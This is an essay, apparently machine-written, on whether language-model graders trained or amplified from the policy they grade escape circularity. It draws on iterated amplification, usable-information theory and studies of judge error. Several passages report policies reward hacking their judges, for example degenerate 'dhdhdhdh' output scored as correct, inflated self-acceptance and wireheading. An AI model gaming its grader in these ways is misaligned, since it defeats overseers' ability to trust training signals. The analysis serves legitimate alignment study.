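# Amplified graders: whether decomposition, ensembling and extra inference compute escape circularity

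## The circularity objection and the reply from amplification

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. The model first learns to predict text. It then produces outputs, something scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring outputs more likely, often through reinforcement learning. The model in training is the policy, the score is the reward, and whatever produces the score is the grader. For a game of Go or a sorting program, the grader can be a few lines of code. Most useful work has no such check, but the training signal still has to come from somewhere, as OpenAI (2018) pointed out in *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification*. For years it came mostly from people, but it increasingly comes from another language model, called a judge when it gives verdicts.

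Suppose a model is being trained to summarise research papers. Given the report of a drug trial, this model, called the policy, writes eight summaries. The grader is a second copy of the model with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts). It receives the paper and one summary at a time, with an instruction to mark accuracy and coverage from 0 to 10. The training update then favours the summaries that scored 9 over those that scored 4. Nobody outside this loop has read the paper or the summaries, so the developer needs gold labels to learn whether the summaries are improving. Gold labels are trusted verdicts from outside the loop, such as those of a statistician who checks each claim against the trial's tables. If the grader's marks rise and the statistician's do not, the policy is reward hacking, which means it raises its score by exploiting the grader's mistakes without improving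 the summaries.

Large developers already train this way. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese family of models, describes a policy network that grades its own answers on tasks that are hard to verify, with training that improves its judging and answering together. The developers also curate data guided by rubrics (lists of what a good answer must contain), so the process has some outside input, but the model is still trained on its own verdicts.

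### Two forms of the objection

Critics call this circular. *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*, an evaluation guide from the University of New Hampshire, uses the word for a judge whose prompt closely mirrors the prompt that produced the text, and compares it to a fifth-grader marking their own paper. The guide is about measuring systems. The circularity objection to training adds the worry that the mistaken marks shape the next version of the model. This objection has two forms, which people often treat as one.

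The informational form of the objection is that the judge's mark contains no information that the policy could not, in principle, have computed alone. The judge computes the mark from the text in front of it and its own weights, which are the same as the policy's. If the policy misreads a hazard ratio of 0.7 as a 70% fall in risk (it means roughly a 30% fall in the rate of events), the judge makes the same error and gives the wrong sentence full marks.

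Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested how much a grader's knowledge matters in 814 reinforcement learning runs on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered short factual questions from memory or said "I don't know", earning 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for abstaining. Some graders had the answer key or saw the reference answer, one was a far stronger model, and others were about the same size as the model being trained. On new questions, training with the three best-informed graders changed 1.5 to 2.0 answers in a hundred from wrong to right and 1.1 to 1.5 from right to wrong. A control grader that had been given no answers produced similar changes. After subtracting these, Yue and Vance attribute about one corrected answer per hundred to the graders' knowledge.

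The result supports the critics' view that reward selects among answers the policy already gives, but it undercuts their emphasis on what the grader knows, since a grader that knew everything barely did better. The grader's doubt about whole kinds of question did carry over to the policy. One strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, and the policy then refused to give 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, on questions it had never trained on. These questions test recall, where extra reasoning helps little, so the finding may not extend to tasks where reasoning matters more.

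*Grad2Reward* (2026) offers some direct evidence against the simplest version of the objection. A policy of 1.5 billion parameters that judged its own open-ended answers did nearly as well on four benchmarks as the same policy did with judges of up to 30 billion parameters. This does not show that the self-judge was right, because two policies can score alike when their judges make the same mistakes. The measurement also relies on outside knowledge, since physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, one of the four benchmarks.

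The optimisation form of the objection applies even to a grader that lacks no relevant knowledge, as long as it makes some mistakes and the policy can reach them. Let the judge's score for an output be *J = R + e*, where *R* is the quality that a gold label would record and *e* is the judge's error. Training can raise the average of *J* either by raising *R* or by finding outputs where *e* is large and positive, and the update reinforces both in the same way. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) works through the limiting case, where the model's reward is the grade it gives itself. The model then earns more by giving any output a perfect grade than by honestly assessing imperfect work. The summary writer cannot set its own grade, but it can influence the grade through the text it gives the judge.

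Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave an example in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A policy trained on maths against a language-model judge suddenly reached a perfect reward. Its solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge gave a 100% chance of being correct. Karpathy thinks training against such a judge works for ten or twenty steps but not for a thousand, and that patching each exploit leaves others.

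Errors that look correct are more worrying than nonsense, which is easy to spot. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured such errors in a model trained on its own verdicts. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered grade-school maths problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning and so kept its accuracy low. It then judged its own answers and was trained towards the ones it had accepted. Zhou used gold answers only to audit the result. Over two rounds, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that was correct stayed near 0.20. A control run that rewarded exact matches with the gold answers showed no such inflation, which suggests that the judge's verdicts caused it.

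Zhou also gives the arithmetic. Let *a* be the policy's true accuracy, *f* the rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers, and *m* the rate at which it rejects right ones. The judge accepts a share *a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*f* of all answers, so it overstates accuracy by

(1 − *a*)*f* − *am*,

which can never exceed 1 − *a*. A policy that is usually right leaves little room for this kind of hacking. With reasoning switched on and a starting accuracy of 0.84, the gap after training was only 0.09. Nor is the collapse inevitable where there is room: when Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, three runs out of five inflated and two did not. The exposed cases are the hard ones, though, and those are where a developer most wants a judge.

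### The reply: a grader that is stronger than the policy

The standard reply predates language-model judges and comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who asked how to train a system to do work that no person can evaluate. He starts from the condition that the overseer must be smarter than the agent it trains, or more exactly, better informed about what counts as good. Under that condition, the agent has no private knowledge of where the overseer goes wrong, so its best guess at what will score well is also its best guess at what is good. Otherwise, the agent can exploit the difference between what scores well and what is good. The overseer needs somewhat more than general intelligence. To judge whether a painting is original, for example, it may need to know every existing painting, while an agent can copy a painting after seeing only that one.

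A copy of the policy seems to fail this condition. Christiano proposes building the stronger overseer out of the agent itself.

*Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2016) starts with a question-answering system A. The amplified system, A⁺, gives whatever answer a person can reach within a time limit by calling A as often as they like and using any other tools at hand. Suppose the question is whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, and A cannot answer it directly. The person asks A how solubility is measured, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. A could already provide both figures, but not the sequence of steps that combined them. A⁺ adds those steps by using several calls to A.

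The next step, distillation, trains a new A to give A⁺'s answers directly, in one call. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) trains the agent to imitate the amplified system's answers. It also suggests an alternative in which the amplified system acts as a grader, defining a reward for the agent to maximise. The new A then becomes part of a new A⁺, which can do more because its parts are better, and the loop repeats. The paper describes the agent as chasing a moving target, with the amplified system modestly smarter than the agent alone at every point. Its experiments tried this on toy algorithmic tasks. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, had already run a similar loop, with search as the amplifier and the rules of the game deciding who won.

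If the loop works, the informational form of the objection rests on a mistaken inference from "the grader has the same weights" to "the grader can do no better". Weights determine what a model does with a given input and a given amount of computation, but not how much computation it gets. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of work for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, so a judge that writes out a page of working before it gives a score does far more work than one that replies with only a number. The summary writer has to read a whole paper and compose two hundred words in one go, while its grader can take a single sentence, find the one table it depends on, and redo the division.

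In Zhou's experiment, the policy had to answer without reasoning and got 20% of the problems right, while the judge, which had the same weights, got 93% right when it solved them itself. Yet the judge did not use that ability when scoring a given answer. Even when told to recompute the solution and reject if uncertain, it accepted 72% of the wrong answers. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing, even though the policy's answer was still in view. So extra reasoning helps only if the candidate answer does not influence it.

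Zhou then used the judge's independent solution as the training reward, again without gold answers. The judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers in the audit, so the optimisation problem had gone. The policy's accuracy stayed about flat, but this is weak support for the critics, because the control run with gold answers as the reward gained only 0.03. This setup could hardly have shown much learning from any grader. The test also used maths problems, which end in a number that a program can compare. It is unclear what "commit to your own answer first" should mean for a research summary, which has no such number.

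### From a human director to a model that directs itself

In the original scheme, which Christiano and colleagues write as Amplify^H(X), a human H directs several copies of the agent X. H chooses the subquestions and decides how to use the replies. They say the human must be involved because nothing else defines the goal. In their view, what makes an answer good is implicit in how H combines the replies, which takes value judgments as well as facts. To save labour, they train a model to predict H's choices, but it learns from records of what H did, and they keep updating the model as X changes. They do expect H to delegate more of the work as X improves, perhaps even the choice of subquestions.

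Most current systems start from that end point. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (2025), which cites iterated amplification as a related method, has a model generate its own practice problems and replaces the numerical checker of an earlier system with a language-model judge. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) had one model write several responses and score them, then trained it on pairs of the best and worst. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that many of these methods still begin from supervised training and rely on prompts or judging formats that people wrote. But they no longer have a person who looks at the subanswers and decides what follows from them.

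That makes the circularity objection stronger. When H takes part, each round adds some information that X did not supply, and a person who knows what a hazard ratio is can catch the error when combining the answers. If X replaces H, the same weights choose the questions, answer them and judge the result, so a misconception in those weights can pass through every stage unchallenged. A defender can correctly reply that X learned a fair imitation of H from an enormous amount of human writing, which is why these methods work at all. But X acquired that knowledge before the loop started, and it does not respond to the new mistakes that come up during training.

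In 2017, Christiano described a related danger that exists even with a human in charge. If the overseer consults the agent while training it, the two can settle into a state where the agent manipulates the reward and the manipulated reward favours more manipulation. As remedies, he suggested that the overseer either work without the agent some of the time or consult an older version of it. A system whose policy is also its judge has neither protection unless its developers add one.

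### Four amplifiers and one test

Without a human director, the reply depends entirely on what the extra computation does. Developers now amplify a grader in four main ways. Sampling collects many independent verdicts from the judge on the same summary and takes the average or the majority. With longer reasoning, the judge works through the paper at length before giving a mark. Decomposition splits the grading into smaller questions, such as whether each sentence of the summary matches a particular table, and combines the answers. In debate, one copy attacks the summary, another defends it, and the judge decides after reading both.

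Any of these can make a grader more consistent, and a consistent grader is easily mistaken for an accurate one. Counting errors shows whether accuracy has improved too. Suppose the statistician has checked 1,000 claims from the summaries and a single call to the judge gets 200 of them wrong. If an amplified judge corrects 90 of those verdicts but gets 30 others wrong that were right before, it makes 140 errors and is more accurate. If it now gives the same verdict on nearly every repeat run but still makes 200 errors, amplification has made it more consistent without making it more accurate.

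The same count applies to the policy after training. Training can move probability towards answers that a model already favours, which researchers call sharpening. If the model gave the same answer to a question in 60% of attempts, it now gives that answer nearly always, whether it is right or wrong. The training loop's own signals can't distinguish the two cases. A gain therefore counts as real here when it lowers error against gold labels, and as redistribution when it only makes the model surer of the answers it already had. If training also used gold labels, a stronger judge or an exact checker, a fall in error may be real without being caused by amplification.

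## What extra computation can and cannot add

A grader can mark a claim wrongly because it has not worked out what the available facts imply, or because it lacks a fact. Suppose a summary of the drug trial claims that the drug cut deaths by 70%. The paper's table lists 120 deaths among 1,000 patients on placebo and 84 among 1,000 on the drug, so the true fall is 30%, and a grader that does the division will find the mistake. Now suppose one hospital recorded eleven deaths too late for publication. Neither the paper nor the model's training data mentions them, so the grader cannot find them by reasoning for longer.

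Critics who call self-grading circular usually have something like the missing deaths in mind, while defenders of amplification are thinking of the division.

### Information that a bounded reasoner can use

The critics' point has an exact form in information theory, the data-processing inequality. Let *Y* be the correct mark, and let *X* be everything the grader has to go on: its weights, its instructions, the paper and the summary. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*) measures how far knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. For any computation *t* that the grader performs on *X*,

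*I*(*t*(*X*); *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*).

Voting, longer reasoning and debate between copies of the grader are all computations on *X*. Sampling adds random draws, but these are unrelated to *Y* and so don't help.

The inequality takes no account of how hard it is to extract the information, which makes it a poor guide to what a real grader can do. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with intercepted messages in code. In the ordinary sense the messages contain the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt them, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a set *V* of predictors that the reasoner is able to run. Let *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y*|*X*) be the lowest average surprise that any predictor in *V* achieves when it sees *X*, where surprise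 is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer. Let *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y*|∅) be the same quantity when the predictor sees nothing. The usable information is

*I*<sub>V</sub>(*X* → *Y*) = *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y*|∅) − *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y*|*X*).

For someone who can read but can't break codes, this is close to zero before decryption and large afterwards. Computation has created usable information.

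For a grader, a short call and ten pages of reasoning correspond to different sets *V*. The longer call can do everything the short one can and more, so in principle it can lower *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y*|*X*) but not raise it. Xu and colleagues also prove that this gain is limited. However large *V* becomes, *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y*|*X*) never falls below the uncertainty left to a reasoner with unlimited computing power. And if *X* is independent of *Y*, the usable information is zero for every *V*. This is roughly the situation with the eleven late deaths.

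Some conclusions are infeasible to compute even when the facts fully determine them. *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (2026) gives an extreme example using a one-way permutation, a function that maps each string of *n* bits to a unique string of the same length and is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The output contains the same *n* bits of information as the input. But if one-way permutations exist, no predictor that sees only the output and runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*) can do appreciably better than chance at telling whether a random selection of the input's bits contains an odd or even number of ones. So showing that an answer is implicit in the weights is not enough to defend amplification.

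The definition of usable information also assumes that the grader uses the best predictor in *V*. A real grader may do worse, as Zhou's judge did before it had to commit to its own answer.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define epiplexity as the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, excluding whatever looks random to it. One of their examples is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned from the rules of its games and from playing against itself. By classical measures, its weights contain hardly any information beyond a short description of the rules and the training algorithm, yet it plays better than any human.

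So computation alone can produce useful knowledge. AlphaZero is weaker evidence for a model that grades its own summaries, because no rules determine whether a summary is good in the way that the rules of a game determine who won. Finzi and colleagues also warn that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has learned, whether or not that structure is relevant to a given task. A consistent habit of misreading hazard ratios would also count as structure.

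### Reachability and obstructions

Christiano's 2016 proposal for capability amplification formalized the question of which systems repeated amplification can reach from a weak starting system. In this formalization, *A* ⪰ *C* means that people would be at least as happy with policy *A* as with policy *C* in every situation likely to arise in practice, and *A*⁺ is the amplified version of *A*. *C* is reachable from *A* if *A*⁺ ⪰ *C*, or if some intermediate policy *B* is reachable from *A* and *C* is reachable from *B*. *B* may be worse than *A*⁺, so the definition allows for losses from distillation in each round.

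If some policies are unreachable, there must be an obstruction, which is a division of all policies into a lower set 𝓛 and a higher set 𝓗 such that amplifying a member of 𝓛 never produces anything as good as a member of 𝓗. Christiano hoped to find both a procedure that reaches many policies and a matching obstruction, which would show that the procedure can reach no more.

To find the limit of his procedure, he starts from an empty policy ∅ that does nothing. Its amplification ∅⁺ is whatever a person *H* can do within the time limit without a model's help. The next step, ∅⁺⁺, is what *H* can do while calling on ∅⁺. Since ∅⁺ is just *H* working alone, ∅⁺⁺ is equivalent to a larger arrangement of copies of *H*, and the same substitution works in every later round. Under some simple assumptions about how the sequence behaves, it converges to a fixed point Ω, which further amplification leaves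 unchanged. Nobody could run Ω, but it has a short definition, and the procedure cannot reach any ability that Ω lacks.

Christiano did not claim to know how much Ω can do. He thought it looked hard, for example, to write a very good textbook on general relativity using copies of *H* if *H* works for one day and has never encountered calculus. The understanding might have to be spread over a huge number of copies, none of whom understands the theory, and they would still have to write sentences that explain it correctly.

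He could show one definite limit. In his example, a person's brain stores a random function *f*, which assigns a 0 or a 1 to every string of bits. The only way to find a value of *f* is to read the person a string, at one bit per second, and hear the answer. If the amplification procedure lasts ten seconds, the person can hear at most ten bits, so the procedure never yields *f* for a string of eleven. Calling on *A* doesn't help when *A* also knows *f* only for strings of up to ten bits, because *f* is random and its values on short strings give no information about its values on longer ones. The amplified system therefore has the same limit as *A*, and so does every system after it. The policies that know *f* only up to ten bits form the lower set of an obstruction.

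Whether such a limit matters depends on what the information is about. Christiano's example was knowledge of human values, some of which may take longer than a day with one person to learn. He thought the procedure could work despite this limit, because a system with a basic grasp of what people want could stay under their control and later learn the rest from them, as new information from outside.

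The argument also applies to a grader without a human director, with the model *X* replacing *H*. If each round trains the next model only on what the previous one computed, the same substitution turns all the rounds into one large computation on the original weights, the prompts and some random draws. The circularity objection is right about facts that none of these contain, such as the late deaths, which are like *f* on an eleven-bit string. But a large computation on the original weights can do a great deal that a single call can't, and how much is an empirical question about the model.

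### What repeated thinking converges to

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pressed Christiano on that question with an example about Go. In it, a recurrent neural network, which updates its internal state step by step, chooses somewhat better moves when it runs for more steps. A naive amplifier trains a second network to predict the state that the first would reach after 100 steps. It then starts the first network from that predicted state, runs it for another 200 steps and trains the second network to predict the result. If this could continue indefinitely, the system would keep getting better at Go without ever finishing a game.

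Yudkowsky argued that the comparison with AlphaGo fails because nothing guarantees that the network keeps improving as it runs. By assumption, it settles at some level or drifts among several opinions, and it has no outside measure of winning, such as the rules of Go gave AlphaGo, for checking whether its latest opinion is better than the last. So amplification works only to the extent that whatever it amplifies could become very smart by thinking for long enough.

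Christiano agreed that amplification does no better than letting the human think for arbitrarily long. He did not consider this a strong objection, because he expected humans, even those with only a short time, to converge eventually on good enough answers to the questions we face. Yudkowsky accepted something close to this for a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano, but not for people who each work for a single day.

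After this exchange, the case for amplification depends on the claim that people can correct their own mistakes by argument. They have a long record of doing so, although they have also had experiments to help them. A language model that imitates human reasoning may have inherited some of that ability, but the formalism doesn't guarantee it, and a grader can also converge on a wrong reading of the hazard ratio.

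In 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. A comment on the announcement, *Prize for probable problems*, proposed an experiment with AlphaZero. The calculation that decides who won in AlphaZero is fixed, always correct and does not depend on the player's judgment. The commenter suggested rebuilding the system without that independence to see whether training became unstable. Using a copy of a policy to grade that policy's summaries is an unplanned version of this experiment.

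Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI alignment, later asked whether experience with language models had already settled the matter. AI companies were improving their models mainly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an exact check, such as a known answer or a set of software tests, supplies the reward. He suspected this was because models, even after training on nearly all human output, reasoned too poorly for iterated amplification to raise their capability to arbitrary levels. If so, he asked whether the fault lay in the models, in human reasoning, or in reasoning itself.

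One commenter blamed both a fixable deficiency in the models and missing evidence, which no reasoning can make up for. In the terms of Xu and colleagues, more thinking brings usable information closer to the full amount but cannot take it further. Looking also often takes far less effort than deducing, and in chaotic systems such as the weather, small measurement errors grow until no amount of thought can recover the forecast. The same commenter pointed out that reinforcement learning with exact checks has something like amplification at its core, since the model takes a long time to solve a problem and then learns to solve it faster. Another participant agreed but added that this requires a good sense of which lines of search are promising. They thought the models had gained that sense, up to the human range and somewhat beyond, from the many checkable examples of mathematics and programming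 on the internet.

These answers make later progress hard to interpret. A model that has become excellent at mathematics through training with exact checks may now reason well enough to be worth amplifying, but that is not evidence that amplification alone would have made it excellent.

### From better judging to better answers

Two papers from late 2024 formalise the hope that models can improve themselves. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) accept that self-training cannot create information absent from the model. They argue that it brings out hidden knowledge, meaning good answers that the model can recognise but seldom produces. They define a self-reward as any score computed from the base model alone, such as its confidence or its verdict as a judge, and sharpening as shifting the model towards the answers with the highest self-reward.

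Their theorems use the simplest self-reward, log π(*y*|*x*), where π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the base model π gives to the whole answer *y* when the prompt is *x*. Computing this for a given answer is easy. Finding the most probable answer, *y*\*(*x*), is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known method does it efficiently. The hidden knowledge sits in that difference. How much sampling it takes to extract it depends on a coverage coefficient,

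*C* = E[1/π(*y*\*(*x*)|*x*)],

where E is the average over prompts. If the model produces its most probable answer once in 100 attempts on every prompt, *C* is 100, and if it does so once in a million, *C* is a million. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method which only draws answers and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows almost in proportion to *C*. A simple recipe comes close to this minimum: draw many answers to each prompt, keep the one with the highest self-reward, and train on those.

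The guarantee for the simple recipe assumes that the trained model can represent the distribution of selected answers (realizability), and it is useful only where coverage is good. The reinforcement learning version also requires the top answer to be more probable than every other answer by some fixed factor, called a margin. A version that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid the dependence on coverage, but only for model classes with extra structure.

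The theorems guarantee that training reaches the model's most probable answer. The biggest assumption, which they don't prove, is that this answer is right. If the model's most probable reading of a hazard ratio of 0.7 is mistakenly a 70% fall in risk, successful sharpening makes the model give that reading nearly every time. Huang and colleagues treat the link between self-reward and quality as a hypothesis to test. With 2024 models, choosing the most probable of 50 answers often beat ordinary decoding, without using outside labels. The hypothesis failed in Zhou's later experiment, where the judge accepted more and more answers while accuracy stayed flat.

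Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define a quantity that measures the link. Let *J*(*f*) be the average true quality of the answers from policy *f*, and let *f*[*w*<sub>g</sub>] be the distribution that results when grader *g* filters or reweights them. The generation-verification gap is

gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*[*w*<sub>g</sub>]) − *J*(*f*).

Suppose that 40 of 100 summaries are accurate and the grader keeps 50, of which 30 are accurate. Accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, so the gap is 20 percentage points. A grader that accepts everything has a gap of zero, however confident its verdicts are.

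Training helps only if the policy's answers to a prompt vary in quality, the grader favours the better ones, and the update closely reproduces the filtered distribution. The gain in one round is then at least the gap minus the update error. Since *J* is true quality, a developer needs gold labels to measure the gap, even if training never uses them.

In experiments that are now mainly of historical interest, Song and colleagues gave models small sudoku puzzles, a task whose general form is much easier to check than to solve. Most models gained nothing from filtering their answers by their own verdicts. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, solved about 9% of the puzzles, and filtering added 17 points, but the 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing. A task that is easy to check in theory can still be too hard for a particular model to check. On trivia questions the gain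 stayed below one point at every size, and Song and colleagues concluded that for facts, checking is about as hard as answering.

Later work complicates that conclusion. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a disease that does not exist. The models consistently learned to recognise a correct answer before they could supply it. Existing commercial models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, showed a similar pattern on real facts. They could neither state nor verify the results of events with very little coverage, such as old lottery draws. With more coverage they could verify a result but not state it, and with a great deal they could do both.

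The two studies measured different things, which may explain part of their disagreement. Davidson and colleagues mainly showed the model a correct and an incorrect answer that it had not written, whereas Song and colleagues had the model filter its own answers. The ability to recognise a correct answer does not help a model filter its samples if none of them is correct.

Davidson and colleagues also retrained the models on changed facts. The models then gave the new answer to open questions, but accepted both the new and the old answer when asked whether a given answer was right. Such a grader could approve an outdated figure no matter how many times a developer sampled its verdict. It might well catch the figure if it had to state its own answer before looking, as in Zhou's experiment.

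### Three kinds of grading error

The cause of a grader's errors determines which ones an amplifier can remove. In the earlier example, the statistician checked 1,000 claims, and the judge, called once per claim, gave the wrong verdict on 200. We can divide those 200 errors by cause. All the figures in this example are invented.

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 claims and makes 200 errors. Eighty are random errors, which change from one sample to the next. They come from 400 claims on which the judge has a one-in-five chance of being wrong each time. Another 60 are effort-limited errors, which the judge would correct if it reasoned longer or split the task up. The last 60 are shared errors, which recur across samples and similar models, and which the policy also makes. The judge is always right on the remaining 480 claims.

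Repeated sampling reduces random errors. A majority vote over five independent verdicts cuts the expected number of these errors from 80 to about 23, and a vote over fifteen cuts it to about 2. This works because the judge is right more often than not on each of the 400 claims. If it were wrong 60% of the time on some claim, voting would make the wrong verdict nearly certain with enough votes. Voting doesn't change the effort-limited and shared errors, because the judge gives the same verdict every time. Adding other kinds of judges helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ, and judges often make the same mistakes.

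Longer reasoning and decomposition catch the effort-limited errors by giving the judge time to do the division or directing it to the right table. Debate can also catch them when the attacker points to a table the judge skipped. But if the attacker, defender and judge all misread the hazard ratio in the same way, none of them will object to the error.

Distinguishing an effort-limited error from a shared one requires an experiment. Suppose the judge approves the claim of a 70% fall in risk. If it can define a hazard ratio correctly when asked, the error came from failing to apply that definition, and a better procedure can fix it. If its definition contains the same mistake, more steps will only build on it. Which errors are effort-limited also depends on the model and the budget, since a more capable model may be able to work out what an earlier one could not.

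| Grading procedure | Errors it can reach | Errors left at best |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | None | 200 |
| Many samples with a majority vote | 80 random | 120 |
| Longer reasoning, decomposition or debate between copies | 60 effort-limited | 140 |
| Sampling combined with any of these | 80 random and 60 effort-limited | 60 |
| The combination with outside information added | All 200 | 0 |

These are best cases because they assume that each procedure fixes every error it can and introduces none. A judge that reasons at length can also change a correct verdict to a wrong one.

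The 60 shared errors matter more in training than the same number of random errors would. A random error may reward a false claim on one attempt but not on the next, so it mostly adds noise to the updates. A shared error that favours a false claim rewards it every time. The 6% error rate also applies only to claims the original policy wrote, so reward hacking can raise it even though the judge is no worse. Christiano listed this sort of possibility in *Prize for probable problems*, writing that some errors may be "amplified by amplification" and hard to control.

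### How many gold labels a judge can replace

A developer can find random errors by repeating a call and some effort-limited errors by running a longer one. Finding shared errors requires outside information, usually gold labels, which are expensive. The obvious way to save money is to buy gold labels for a few items and use the judge to label the rest.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) worked out in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* how many gold labels this can save. They consider a developer evaluating a finished model with a large number of the judge's marks and *n* items that also have gold labels. The method corrects the judge's average mark by the average difference between the gold label and the judge's mark on those *n* items. This removes the judge's bias on average, whatever its cause. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the gold labels, the resulting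 estimate is at most as precise as one from *n*/(1 − ρ²) gold labels alone.

Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² is at most one half when the judge agrees with the gold labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. The judge can then at best halve the number of gold labels needed, so an evaluation that needed 1,000 still needs at least 500, even if the judge marks a million more items for free.

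The theorem assumes that each verdict is either right or wrong, that the estimate must be unbiased, and that the developer picks items uniformly at random. A related result covers judges that give probabilities, but only for the correction method just described. A better sampling method might save somewhat more, but it rarely did in the paper's experiments. Those experiments used models from 2024. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one.

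The bound limits how far a judge can reduce the number of gold labels a developer needs to check whether a policy has learned something. It does not apply to training, and a policy may well learn something from a judge weaker than itself. High agreement does not remove the need for gold labels, because a judge that agrees with them on 80% of items can still overstate a model's accuracy by up to 20 points if all its mistakes favour the model.

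Amplification can raise the ceiling on the saving. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes only a fraction ε of the evaluated model's mistakes, the ceiling rises from 2 to 2/ε. Suppose the policy being evaluated gets 150 of the 1,000 claims wrong. The single-call judge makes 200 errors, so the ceiling stays at 2. The fully amplified judge makes 60, so ε is 0.4 and the ceiling is 5. That would be a real saving, but finding out that the judge makes 60 errors requires gold labels.

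Later studies of judges support this. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), correcting a judge's errors requires human-labelled data, and a correction that works for one model may fail for another. That is a problem in training, because every update changes the policy slightly. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a test in which a judge helped find the best items in a set. Choosing the comparisons better without allowing for the judge's bias raised the share of top items found only from 0.50 to 0.51, because it mostly made the estimate of a wrong ranking more precise. Allowing for the bias alone raised the share to 0.61, and doing both raised it to 0.82.

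### How outside information gets in

The name of a training method does not reliably show whether it uses outside information. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), counts a method as self-improvement if the loop runs without continuing human supervision. This definition allows teacher models, verifiers and reward models, any of which may bring in knowledge that the policy lacks. The survey also describes data that a model generates from its own parameters as new experience. Such data may be useful for practice, but they contain no outside information.

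Christiano's original scheme brought in outside information through human direction. A rubric written before training also brings in information, but it cannot adapt to mistakes that appear later.

Tools differ in whether they give the grader new information. A search engine could lead it to a trial registry that lists the eleven late deaths, which it could not have discovered by reasoning alone. A calculator computes reliably, which removes errors caused by limited effort, but it only works out what its inputs already imply and can't supply missing facts. Software tests written by a person do add information, because they specify what that person thinks the program should do.

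Experiments add observations. Yang and colleagues include methods in which a model runs code or acts in a simulator and learns from the result. Such a result can contradict a belief shared by the policy and every copy of its judge. The value of a simulated result depends on how accurately the simulator represents the world.

Reference answers are the most direct route and the easiest to overlook. They enter when they serve as the reward, but also when a developer uses them to set the judge's threshold, choose among prompts or decide when to stop training. Even a few can help a lot. Song and colleagues point out that a grader whose scores run opposite to the truth becomes useful once a small labelled set shows that the scores need reversing.

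## Combining many samples or many judges

The simplest way to amplify a grader is to ask for several verdicts and take the majority. The mathematical case for this is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes a question with one right and one wrong answer, and voters who each pick the right one with the same probability *p*, independently of one another. If *p* is above one half, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right majority, and the probability approaches 1 as the jury grows. If *p* is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right, so the best jury is a single person.

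Take nine judges who are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right when at least five of them are, which has probability

Σ C(9, *i*) × 0.7<sup>*i*</sup> × 0.3<sup>9−*i*</sup> ≈ 0.90, summing over *i* = 5 to 9.

If 25 judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they always voted alike, the majority would be right only 70% of the time, like any one of them. Real judges' errors are partly correlated, so the accuracy of their majority falls somewhere in between.

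To find out where, write down a 1 for every item a judge gets wrong and a 0 for every item it gets right. Let φ be the average correlation between two judges' records. It is 0 if one judge's mistakes don't help to predict another's, and 1 if they always err together. If each record has variance σ², the average of *k* records has variance (σ²/*k*)(1 + (*k* − 1)φ), while the average of *n* independent records has variance σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

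*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

With φ = 0.2, nine judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones, and no panel, however large, is worth more than 1/φ = 5.

The effective number of votes measures how much independent evidence a panel provides, not how often its majority is right. The invented judge described earlier got 200 of 1,000 claims wrong, with a one-in-five chance of error on 400 claims and certain error on 120. The errors of any two calls to it have a correlation (φ) of 0.6, so five calls count as about 1.5 independent votes, yet voting still cuts the errors from 200 to about 143. A second invented judge errs 68% of the time on 294 claims and never on the others. It also makes 200 errors and has a φ of 0.6, but a vote over five calls raises its errors to about 238.

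### Repeated samples of one model

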